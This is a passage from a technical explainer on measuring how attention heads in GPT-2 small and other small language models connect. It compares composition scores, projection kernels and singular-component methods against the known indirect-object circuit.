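Yamagiwa and colleagues also report an average score of 0.05 in GPT-2 small, which is above the floor. This average doesn't show whether later heads tend not to read what earlier heads write, because it comes from comparing weights only within each type (queries with queries, keys with keys, values with values and outputs with outputs). A very low average was hardly possible anyway, because 144 heads can't all write to separate subspaces when there is room for only twelve perpendicular ones.

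### What should the baseline randomise?

The simplest baseline replaces both maps with random matrices of the same shapes. Elhage and colleagues used this baseline but, as Yamagiwa and colleagues point out, didn't specify the distribution they drew the matrices from. For their own two-layer model, with eight heads per layer, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew 64 pairs of matrices with normally distributed entries, subtracted the average score of these pairs from each measured score, and set negative results to zero. This makes the diagram easier to read, but it also hides cases where a later map reads less of an earlier map's output than expected by chance.

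Matrices with independent normal entries have no preferred direction, so their average squared score is exactly 1/d. Random rotations give the same average but a different spread of scores. The strength of a random QK matrix built from two random 64 by 768 matrices is distributed almost as evenly as that of a map with 55 equal singular values, so scores between such matrices stay very close to 0.036. Compared with that narrow range, a trained pair with a few dominant directions can have a score that looks extraordinary even when its directions line up no better than chance.

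Random rotation avoids this problem because it keeps each map's singular values. The variance formula then gives the right spread of scores for each pair of maps. When one or two directions dominate, the distribution of scores has a long upper tail, so simulating several thousand rotations is safer than counting standard deviations.

Random rotation can't account for trained heads favouring some directions of the stream over others. If many heads write partly along the same direction and many later heads read it, a large number of pairs will exceed the floor. Their scores show that training has shaped the weights, but not that any particular pair has a special connection. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a related problem with their own measure of subspace overlap. Even the type of weight pairing that best matched their random distribution had a noticeably different spread. They advise caution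 with significance tests based on that distribution and recommend a baseline built from the observed weights.

For the composition score, such a baseline can come from the other heads of the same model. We can compare the score for an earlier head A and a later head B with A's scores for other later heads and B's scores for other earlier heads. A score of 0.10 stands out if A usually scores about 0.04. The comparison is less useful near the start of the model, because a head in the second layer of GPT-2 small, for example, has only twelve earlier heads. It can also miss a head that supplies information to every later head, because none of that head's scores will stand out.

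Other heads are a better baseline than random rotation for choosing which pairs to investigate. Random rotation is better for testing whether two maps are aligned at all, including when a head is aligned with many others.

### The strongest signal instead of the total

The Frobenius norm adds up the signal over every input direction. To find out whether there is at least one strong path from A to B, we can use spectral norms:

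S(B, A) = ‖BA‖₂ / (‖B‖₂ ‖A‖₂)

This ratio also lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 when A's strongest output direction coincides with B's strongest input direction, regardless of how their other directions align.

Suppose two heads each have 64 equal singular values and share exactly one direction, with all their other directions perpendicular. The spectral ratio is 1, but the composition score is only 1/64, or 0.016, which is less than half the floor. The heads overlap less than unrelated heads would, but one path still connects them at full strength. A composition score below the floor therefore doesn't rule out a useful connection.

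The opposite can also happen. Suppose two heads each have one direction with a singular value of 8 and 63 directions with a singular value of 1. The weak directions of the two heads coincide, and each strong direction is perpendicular to everything in the other head. The composite then has 63 singular values of 1, so its Frobenius norm is 7.9 and its spectral norm is 1. The composition score is 0.06, well above the floor, but the spectral ratio is 1/64, or 0.016, which is less than half of what random rotations would typically give.

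The spectral ratio can be at most 1, but its average for unrelated maps depends heavily on their singular values. For unrelated maps of rank one in 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.03. For unrelated heads with 64 equal singular values, it is about 0.54, because two random 64-dimensional subspaces nearly always contain a pair of directions less than 60 degrees apart. A spectral ratio of 0.5 could therefore be strong evidence of a connection between two heads with one dominant direction each, but no evidence of one between two heads that spread their strength evenly across many directions.

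## How can overlap of directions be measured apart from their strength?

The composition score and the spectral ratio depend on both strength and angles. We can isolate the angles by discarding the singular values and comparing the subspace the earlier head writes to with the subspace the later head reads from.

### Principal angles

Two lines through the origin have one angle between them, while two 64-dimensional subspaces have 64, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the angle between the planes.

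There is no need to search for these vectors. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of the write subspace, meaning perpendicular unit vectors that span it, and let U′ be the same for the read subspace. Every unit vector in the write subspace has the form Ug, where g is a list of 64 coefficients with length one, and every unit vector in the read subspace has the form U′g′. The cosine of the angle between them is

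(Ug)ᵀ(U′g′) = gᵀ(UᵀU′)g′

The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of UᵀU′. If g and g′ must also be perpendicular to the first pair of coefficient lists, the maximum is the second singular value, and so on:

cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀU′)

For two attention heads, an SVD of the earlier head's W_O gives U, and an SVD of the later head's W_Qᵀ, W_Kᵀ or W_Vᵀ gives U′. The matrix UᵀU′ is only 64 by 64. Its singular values don't depend on which orthonormal bases the program returns, because changing either basis only multiplies UᵀU′ on one side by an orthogonal matrix.

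### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues turn the angles into one number with the projection kernel, which they take from a 2008 paper by Hamm and Lee on learning with subspaces:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₘ = ‖UᵀU′‖_F²

where m is the dimension of each subspace, 64 here. The kernel is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and m if they are the same.

It is also the composition score in disguise. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto the write subspace, and P′ = U′U′ᵀ projects onto the read subspace. Each has m singular values equal to 1 and no others above zero, so its Frobenius norm is √m. The squared norm of the product P′P is the projection kernel. Therefore

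C(P′, P) = √PK / m,  or  PK = (m · C(P′, P))²

The kernel sums the same 4,096 squared cosines as the composition score's expansion into pairs of directions, but weights each by 1 instead of pᵢqⱼ. Dividing the sum by 64 gives the surviving share for a head that writes equally strongly along all of its directions.

When vectors from one common orthonormal set span both subspaces, the kernel equals the number of dimensions they share. If the first subspace uses vectors 1 to 64 of the set and the second uses vectors 61 to 124, the kernel is 4. Unlike the earlier dimension count, the kernel changes smoothly. A pair of directions 89.9 degrees apart adds only 0.000003 to it.

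For most subspaces, though, the value isn't a count of shared directions. A kernel of 4 could come from four shared directions and 60 perpendicular ones, or from 64 pairs of directions that are each about 75.5 degrees apart. In the first case, a message written along a shared direction arrives at full length, while in the second, every message arrives at a quarter of its length. Distinguishing these cases requires the list of principal angles, because the sum of their squared cosines is 4 in both.

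The kernel also excludes the matrices that the composition score includes from the other side of each head. For a link from one head's output to another's keys, the kernel uses only W_O and W_K. Swapping the strengths in W_V cut the K score tenfold in the earlier example, but it leaves the kernel at 1 out of a possible 2.

### The overlap of unrelated subspaces

Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream have an average kernel of m²/d = 64²/768, or 5.33. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare this to putting red balls in 64 of 768 boxes chosen at random, then blue balls in 64 boxes again chosen at random from all 768. Each box has a (64/768)² chance of getting both colours, so on average 768 × (64/768)², or 5.33, boxes do.

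To find the spread as well, they use the fact that rotating both subspaces together changes nothing. One subspace can therefore be the first 64 coordinate axes, and the kernel becomes the sum of the squared entries in a 64 by 64 corner of a random rotation matrix. These entries are not quite independent, because each row and column of a rotation matrix has length one. Taking this into account gives

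Var(PK) = 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

The standard deviation for GPT-2 small is 0.108. Treating the entries as independent would give 0.118, but in a simulation of 100,000 random pairs, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.108 fitted better. The normal shape is an approximation that was checked by simulation but not proved.

Trained weights don't behave like random subspaces, and Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against significance tests based on the random distribution. When they compared weights of the same type across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the average kernel was 7.65, more than twenty standard deviations above the random mean. A kernel of 6 therefore isn't necessarily significant, even though it lies six standard deviations above that mean.

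They use the distribution only to find which kinds of weights overlap unusually. Each head has four matrices, so there are 16 ways to pair a matrix of one head with a matrix of another. For each pairing, they measured how far the observed kernels depart from the random distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The departures were large for outputs paired with later queries, keys or values, for matrices of the same type, and for queries paired with keys. They were small for most other pairings, such as an earlier head's values with a later head's outputs, which the model never multiplies together. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the kernel responds to connections the model has learned.

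### The indirect-object task

To test whether a measure finds real connections, we need a model in which some are already known from other methods. The usual choice is GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Given a text such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 per cent of such prompts right. The task is suitable because the answer is a single token and the likely wrong answer, "John", is known in advance.

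*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the heads that produce the answer. The procedure they carry out has three steps, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also found in the larger GPT-2 medium:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the last token, "to", as a signal against "John".
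3. The signal changes the queries of a last group of heads, which then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Yamagiwa and colleagues use this circuit to sort 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into seven classes. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) defines the roles of the less familiar classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence |
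| Previous token | 10 | Attend to the token before |
| Induction | 6 | Detect the repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the names and lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job if someone disables them |

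The circuit contains a link of each kind. Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads feed the values of S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads feed the queries of name movers. The evidence for these links comes from interventions. For the link into the S-inhibition heads, *Interpretability in the Wild* describes replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs recorded on altered sentences. This reduced the model's preference for the right name at least 88 per cent as much as replacing the S-inhibition heads' own outputs did.

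Twelve of the 36 labels are not from the original circuit. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens that occur twice, scored each head's attention, and added these twelve heads because they behave like members of the duplicate-token, previous-token or induction classes. They also dropped a few original labels that the scores didn't support.

### Do high scores fall on the labelled heads?

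For each kind of link, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by score and checked whether labelled heads came near the top. Precision is the share of the heads selected so far that are labelled, and recall is the share of all labelled heads that have been selected so far. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, because a quarter of the heads are labelled.

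Three other measures were tested besides the projection kernel and the composition score. The simple composition score applies the composition score's formula to only the earlier head's W_O and the later head's W_Q, W_K or W_V. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the lengths and mutual angles of one matrix's 64 columns with those of the other's, after subtracting the average column. Procrustes similarity rotates one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the fit.

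| Measure, GPT-2 small | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Simple composition score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The kernel has the best average and is clearly best on queries and keys. The composition score is barely better than a random ranking on average, and slightly worse than random on queries and values.

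The results for values should make us suspicious of the test itself, because linear CKA and Procrustes similarity do best there, yet neither can detect whether one head reads another's output. If we rotate the earlier head's W_O to a different part of the stream, the lengths of its columns and the angles between them stay the same, so linear CKA doesn't change. Procrustes similarity doesn't change either, because it begins by finding the best rotation. Two heads could have perpendicular subspaces, with nothing passing between them, and still score 1 on both measures.

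They can succeed because the test checks whether the heads in a high-scoring pair have labels, not whether the circuit connects them. Of the 36 heads in the last three layers, 13 have labels, compared with 23 of the 108 heads in earlier layers, so a measure that simply favours late layers will do fairly well. In the diagrams that Yamagiwa and colleagues drew from the top 20 pairs of each kind, linear CKA and Procrustes similarity concentrated on late layers and missed the connections that start early. The composition score instead picked out many unlabelled heads from early layers, where only two of the first 24 heads have labels. This difference in layers may account for some of the gap between the composition score and the kernel.

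Looking for particular links is a better check, and the kernel does reasonably well. Its top 20 output-to-query pairs include links from an S-inhibition head to a name mover and two backup name movers. The composition score's diagrams lack these links. The kernel's top output-to-key pairs include links from previous-token heads to induction heads. Of the 60 arrows in the kernel's diagram, 18 join two labelled heads, compared with 3 of 60 for the composition score.

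It fails on the remaining kind of link, from duplicate-token and induction heads into the values of S-inhibition heads. This link is missing from its top 20 output-to-value pairs, where the only pair with a label at both ends joins a name mover to a backup name mover. The intervention gave the 88 per cent figure for this same link, so a connection can evidently matter a great deal in the model without a large overlap between the two subspaces.

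In the two-layer model where the composition score had detected only one of two expected links, the kernel detected both. These links run from the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The kernel was small for every other pair, including every pair with the second-strongest induction head, so neither measure explains where that head gets its information.

### Results in two other models

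Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the ranking test in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 384 heads, and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a more recent design with 336. Other researchers had already identified heads for the same task in both models. A smaller share of heads is labeled than in GPT-2 small, so a random ranking scores lower.

| Average PR-AUC | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
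| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Simple composition score | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The kernel leads in all three. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are only slightly better than a random ranking in BLOOM and worse than one in Qwen, which fits the suspicion that their good results in GPT-2 small were due to layers. On output-to-value links the kernel again comes second or worse, behind linear CKA in BLOOM and the composition score in Qwen.

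The kernel does better than the original score, and it differs in two ways. It leaves out the heads' other matrices (W_V and its counterpart in the later head), and it ignores the strengths of those it keeps. The simple composition score makes only the first change, so it helps separate the two effects. In GPT-2 small, the first change raises the average by 0.04 and ignoring strength adds another 0.09. In BLOOM, the gains are 0.08 and 0.04, and in Qwen each is about 0.03. Ignoring strength therefore helps in every model, but at least half of the improvement in BLOOM and Qwen comes from leaving out the other matrices.

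The same researchers also tested whether heads of the same class use similar subspaces. They compared, for example, one head's keys with another's, which shows how selective the kernel can be but doesn't measure whether one head reads another's output. GPT-2 small has 15 pairs of induction heads among its 10,296 pairs of heads. Ranking the pairs by the overlap of their key subspaces gives a PR-AUC of 0.685 for finding those 15, compared with 0.066 for the composition score. However, the composition score does better than the kernel for previous-token heads, and Procrustes similarity does better for name movers.

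### Where the two scores disagree

Yamagiwa and colleagues report that the projection kernel and the composition score rank the 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small similarly, with rank correlations of 0.89 for queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent by either measure, the correlations fell to −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values.

Part of this fall in correlation comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair can enter the group by ranking high on only one measure, so the group includes many pairs that are high on one and middling on the other. This would lower the correlation even between two closely related measures. A more informative result is that many of the pairs in the top 3 per cent by composition score alone have a small kernel. We would expect such pairs if a few strong directions line up while the rest of the two subspaces have little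 in common.

This disagreement matters more than the high overall correlation suggests, because researchers generally look only at the top of the list. A wiring diagram of GPT-2 small drawn with one measure would show rather different connections between heads than a diagram drawn with the other.

### The hub in layer 4

The kernel also highlighted L4H7 (layer 4, head 7, both counted from zero), a head outside the seven classes. In the wiring diagram, many arrows run into this head's values, and many run from it to later heads' keys.

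To check this impression, Yamagiwa and colleagues defined two scores. For the inlet score, they take each earlier head's output, find the later head whose subspace overlaps most with it, and add the overlap to that later head's total. For the outlet score, they take what each later head reads, find the earlier head whose output overlaps most with it, and add the overlap to that earlier head's total. L4H7 has the highest inlet score for values, 228 against 181 for the next head, and the highest outlet score for keys, 264 against 192.

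A head that reads from where many heads write, and writes to where many heads read, might just be passing on what is already there. They therefore guessed that L4H7 is an identity head, which attends mostly from each token to itself. They then measured the average attention weight that each head gives to the current token on repeated random text. L4H7 ranked sixth of 144 heads and was the only one of the top six outside the first two layers. BLOOM-560M also has two heads that are both hubs and identity heads.

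The guess was a good one because it used the weights to predict a property of the attention pattern that a separate experiment could have contradicted. But L4H7 scored only 0.36, compared with 0.97 for the clearest identity head, so most of its attention goes elsewhere. It is also unclear what a relay would be for, since the residual stream already carries every earlier output forward. Yamagiwa and colleagues say that separating the head's contribution from the residual stream's would take more work. A natural next step would be to disable L4H7 and see which later heads change.

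### What ignoring strength costs

The projection kernel gives the same weight to a direction that a head barely uses as to its main one. Suppose A writes with strength 10 along e₁ and 0.01 along e₂. The kernel is 1 whether B reads e₁ and e₃ or e₂ and e₃, but B can read almost all of A's output in the first case and only about one millionth of it, by squared norm, in the second.

This would do little harm if heads used their directions about equally. Yamagiwa and colleagues assumed that every weight matrix uses all 64 dimensions, and checked this by computing the effective rank of each matrix in GPT-2 small. The effective rank is 64 if all singular values are equal and close to 1 if a single value dominates. The averages were fairly close to 64, though some heads were noticeably lower, especially in W_O, the matrix that writes the head's output.

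A matrix can have a high effective rank even when most of its squared strength lies along one direction, because effective rank is calculated from the singular values, while the energy of a signal depends on their squares. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1 has an effective rank of 53, but 61 per cent of its squared strength lies along the direction with singular value 10. The kernel would give that direction one sixty-fourth of the weight.

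The best argument for ignoring strength is the objection already raised to the weights in W_V, that singular values are a poor guide to what a head sends on real text. But equal weights also assume something about the output, that the head spreads it evenly over all 64 directions, and there is no particular reason to believe that either. The better rankings favour equal weights over the singular values for finding heads involved in this one task, but they don't show that equal weights are close to the truth. The kernel has one practical advantage, that it barely changes when researchers preprocess the weights in ways that leave the model's output the same.

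Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. All the labels come from a single task, and the composition score might be better at finding connections that this task doesn't use. They suggest trying tasks with other known circuits, such as comparing numbers or completing Python documentation. Heads can also have several functions, which a single label doesn't show. L10H7, for example, is labeled a negative name mover but also scores fairly high as an induction head. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters. Many newer models also share keys and values between heads to save time. In Qwen2-0.5B, 14 query heads in each layer share two sets of key and value weights, so the same matrices enter the comparison several times and produce ties. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore left Qwen out of the search for hubs.

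The kernel is least suited to connections that use very few directions. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small share one direction exactly and are otherwise unrelated. Their kernel would average about 6.2, well above the 5.33 for random subspaces but below the 7.65 that Yamagiwa and colleagues found for an average pair of same-type matrices. The pair would not stand out, even if that one direction carried all the information passed from one head to the other.

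## Can two attention heads be linked through a single direction?

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for links that use only one of a head's 64 directions. They split the earlier head's OV matrix into its SVD components and computed a composition score for each. They write head 6 in layer 8 as 8.6 and number each head's components from zero, strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6.

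### The score of one component

The j-th component of A is Aⱼ = σⱼuⱼaⱼᵀ. Multiplying it by B gives σⱼ(Buⱼ)aⱼᵀ, which has Frobenius norm σⱼ‖Buⱼ‖ because aⱼ has length one. The component itself has norm σⱼ. Its composition score is therefore

C(B, Aⱼ) = σⱼ‖Buⱼ‖ / (‖B‖_F σⱼ) = ‖Buⱼ‖ / ‖B‖_F

The component's own singular value cancels, so the score depends only on the direction uⱼ and on B. The square of the score is the sensitivity share of uⱼ, the fraction of B's squared strength that lies along that direction. The score is highest when uⱼ coincides with B's strongest input direction. If B has 64 equal singular values, this maximum is 0.125. A component can score 0.3 only if at least 9 per cent of B's squared strength lies along B's strongest input direction.

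The full score follows from the component scores. A's input directions aⱼ are perpendicular, so the squared norms of the products BAⱼ add up to ‖BA‖_F². Dividing by the squared norms of A and B gives

C(B, A)² = Σⱼ qⱼ C(B, Aⱼ)²

where qⱼ is again the fraction of A's squared strength in its j-th component. The squared full score is thus a weighted average of the squared component scores, and one high value among 64 barely moves it. Suppose A has 64 equal components, one of which scores 0.3 while the rest score 0.036, the baseline for 768 dimensions. Then

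C² = (0.3² + 63/768) / 64 = 0.0027

and the full score is 0.05. Yamagiwa and colleagues found about the same average score between weights of the same type in GPT-2 small, so this pair would not stand out in a ranking. How well the full score reveals the link depends on how much of A's strength the linked component has.

| Share of A's squared strength in the linked component | Component score | Full score |
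|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 1.6% (one of 64 equal components) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.04 |

We can also split B into components. The score between one component of A and one component of B is |vᵢ·uⱼ|, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction that A's component writes and the direction that B's component reads. This score no longer depends on the strength of either component.

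Picking the highest-scoring of 64 components raises the score expected by chance, because the largest of 64 random values is higher than a typical one. The best of 64 random directions scores about 0.043 on average if B has 64 equal singular values, and about 0.09 if B reads only one direction.

### The inhibition heads of GPT-2 small

Merullo and colleagues began with two known links in the indirect-object circuit, one from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the values of S-inhibition head 7.9 and one from 7.9 to the queries of name mover head 9.9. Linked heads didn't reliably have higher full composition scores than random ones, so the score was little help in finding these links.

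The component scores were much clearer. With 9.9 as the later head, 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for the components of 8.6. Even if 9.9 read only a single direction, chance would produce an outlier this large in at most about one head in a hundred. The other three S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, each had one dominant component too. Head 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which scored far higher with the S-inhibition heads than its other components did. Merullo and colleagues point out that 8.6.2 scores much higher than the full matrix of 8.6. This is weaker evidence, because the full matrix's score is a kind of average over its components, and an average can never exceed its largest term.

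To check whether these components affect the model's behaviour, they set one singular value to zero, rebuilt W_O and W_V from the remaining components, and ran the model on the task. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component from a head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent, but removing head 7.3's component alone had little effect.

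A reduction of 7 to 14 per cent is modest, but the edit removes only one of 64 components from one head and leaves the other S-inhibition heads intact. A more drastic edit kept only one component in each S-inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when that was the component Merullo and colleagues had identified as the link, and to 0.04 when it was the component with the largest singular value. Singular values were a poor guide to which component mattered here, which supports leaving them out of the composition score.

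### What the direction carries

A component writes along a single line, so its output can vary only in size and sign. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of the output direction of 8.10.1 on 200 prompts, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first. Negative multiples made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and positive multiples made it attend less to the second. The replacement discards everything 8.10 had read from the prompt, so the direction itself must cause the effect. The effect depends on a name's position in the text, regardless of which name is there. Random heads and components outside the link did not have this effect.

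The two components of head 3.0 required two directions, which span a plane, instead of one. Adding a vector from this plane to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads, also changed which name head 9.9 attended to less. On long sequences of random tokens, the same two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

Experiments like these can mislead, because pushing the stream along a direction may activate a path that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues had raised this concern about interventions on subspaces. In response, Merullo and colleagues copied the contents of the inhibition directions from one prompt into a minimally different one. This removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35 per cent of cases. The corresponding figures were 111.5 and 45.1 per cent for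 a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this task, and −8 and 0 per cent for their baseline. The directions found from the weights therefore come fairly close in effect to one trained to control the answer.

Merullo and colleagues then tried a task with more than two candidates. Each prompt lists some objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Changing one component was no longer enough, because it could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object but not to the ones in between.

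Adjusting three components together gave much finer control. Merullo and colleagues set 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 to every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which object 9.9 attended to most. The three-dimensional space divided into wedges, roughly one per object. The wedges shrank as the lists grew, and started to break up at around nine or ten objects. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this crowding helps explain why GPT-2 small does worse on longer lists.

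Setting the three components to values suited to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Choosing the values requires knowing where the answer is, so this isn't a way to improve the model in ordinary use. But the results show that these three directions can control which item the model retrieves, well beyond the two-name task.

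A smaller check in another model, Pythia-160M, gave a similar result. One component, 6.6.2, dominated the inhibition signal. Adding this component to versions of the model saved earlier in training strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

### Where the search fails, and how far it gets without inputs

Merullo and colleagues did not find such a channel for key composition. They scored the components of previous-token head 4.11 against the keys of induction head 5.5, and no component scored much higher than the rest.

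A likely reason is that the two kinds of link have to carry different amounts of information. An S-inhibition head only has to indicate one of two positions, so a single direction is enough, with one sign for each position. A previous-token head has to pass on to an induction head which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which would be hard to do reliably along a single direction. If so, the full score or the projection kernel is a better tool for this kind of link. However, Merullo and colleagues show only one pair of heads for key composition, so other pairs may behave differently.

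They also tried to recover the indirect-object circuit without running the model. Starting from component 7.9.6, they looked for earlier heads that write along its input direction and later heads that read along its output direction. Each component connects one input direction to one output direction, so this method can trace a chain through a head. The heads of the known circuit stood out more clearly than with full matrices.

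This result did not come from weights alone, because Merullo and colleagues already knew from earlier work that 7.9 was an S-inhibition head. They also judged by eye how well the circuit's heads stood out, and did not report precision or recall. For a model that nobody has studied, the method would list strong alignments but not show which one to start from.

### Which directions a head uses on real text

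A fixed list of components can't show which ones are active on a given sentence. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, approached the problem from the later head, by splitting its QK matrix and applying each piece to real tokens. For a receiving token x and a token y that it can attend to, the attention score is a sum of 64 terms:

xᵀW_QK y = Σₖ σₖ (x·uₖ)(vₖ·y)

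Here uₖ and vₖ are the directions that the k-th piece reads from x and y. A term is large only if the tokens x and y have large components along uₖ and vₖ respectively, or if σₖ is large enough to compensate.

Terms can be positive or negative, and many cancel. Franco and Crovella therefore treat as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. This usually leaves 20 or fewer large positive terms, and often only two or three. Across 256 prompts for the indirect-object task, each head they examined tended to use the same terms whenever it put more than half its attention on one token.

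| Head | Role | Terms it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous token | Mainly one |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | About six |
| 9.9 | Name mover | A larger set, with some recurring often |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | A broad set |

The pattern fits the heads' roles, since checking whether one token directly precedes another may need only one direction, whereas checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them along many. The counts were also small on 256 unrelated text samples, so small counts are not specific to the indirect-object task.

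However, the counting rule can make ordinary noise look sparse. Suppose the 64 terms are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and their sum is one standard deviation above zero. Removing about four of the largest terms then brings the sum of the rest down to zero. A count of two or three is therefore weak evidence by itself, particularly when the attention score is small.

Interventions provide better evidence. Franco and Crovella traced connections backwards from the three name movers. At each step, they kept the earlier heads that contributed most along the later head's selected directions. They then removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay along these directions. For nearly all the connections they tested, removing this part lowered the model's preference for the correct name, and doubling it raised that preference. These edits typically changed the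 length of the stream vector by less than 1 per cent.

Their trace agrees only moderately with the known circuit. With only the most frequent connections kept, 52 per cent of the heads in the trace belonged to the circuit, and the trace included 69 per cent of the circuit's heads. Some mismatches may reflect gaps in the original circuit rather than errors in the trace. Head 2.8, which is in the trace but not in the circuit, attends to the verb and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6.

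### Singular vectors are orthogonal, but features need not be

These methods assume that singular directions correspond to features, meaning directions that represent some property of the text. This assumption can fail because the singular vectors on each side of a matrix must be perpendicular to one another, but features need not be. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, and then they can't all be perpendicular. If a head uses two features 60 degrees apart, at least one of them must differ from every singular vector.

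Another problem is that when two singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in the same plane gives a valid SVD, so a program's choice is arbitrary. When they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the pair. In the earlier example with 64 equal components, the program might return mixtures of the linked direction and others, and then no component would score 0.3. We can avoid this by searching A's whole write subspace for the direction that B reads most strongly. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for that subspace, the best score is ‖BU‖₂ / ‖B‖_F, whichever basis we use.

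In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) answer the objection by arguing that training changes the features too. They built a small model whose features they could observe directly. Each token was a sum of features, and the model had to reconstruct the strength of every feature from the sum. They also trained an attention head to attend to a token when that token contained one chosen feature and the receiving token contained another.

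Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs of opposites. With the head, the two features it needed lined up with its strongest singular directions, and all the other features became perpendicular to them. The same happened in a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions, where the head had to recognise 20 pairs of features.

The proposed explanation is that the attention task pulls the head's singular directions towards the features the head has to detect, while the reconstruction task penalises overlap between features and so pushes the features apart. In one run with four feature pairs, the pair with the greatest effect on attention aligned first, and the others followed one by one.

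A theorem describes the directions in the simplest case, with fixed features and one relevant pair, x₁ in the receiving token and y₁ in the other. The trained QK matrix has rank one, and its singular directions are proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹x₁  and  Σ_Y⁻¹y₁

where Σ_X is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all features in the receiving token, and Σ_Y is the same for the other token. If the features spread equally in every direction, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the singular directions match the features exactly.

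When features overlap, the direction the formula gives for detecting a feature differs from the direction of the feature itself. Suppose a plane contains only two features, x₁ and x₂, at 60 degrees to each other. The best direction for detecting x₁ is perpendicular to x₂, so that x₂ can't trigger it, and this direction is 30 degrees away from x₁. If an earlier head writes exactly x₁, its output has a cosine of only 0.87 with the direction the later head reads, even if the two heads work together perfectly.

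The theorem assumes a good deal of what it explains. Its training target is a matrix already built from Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁, so it shows that training would find this detector but not that heads in language models have such targets. The reply to the objection also depends on several conditions:

- The features that matter to a head should not outnumber its dimensions. When they did in the small model, some features shared singular directions, though most singular directions still aligned with a feature.
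- The features should be spread fairly evenly. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven they are in GPT-2 and reproduced similar unevenness in the small model. The average cosine between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75, but at 0.75 only 56 per cent of a feature's squared length lies along the singular direction.
- The feature pairs should differ in importance. In the main experiments with several pairs, each pair had a different target strength, which avoids the problem of equal singular values.

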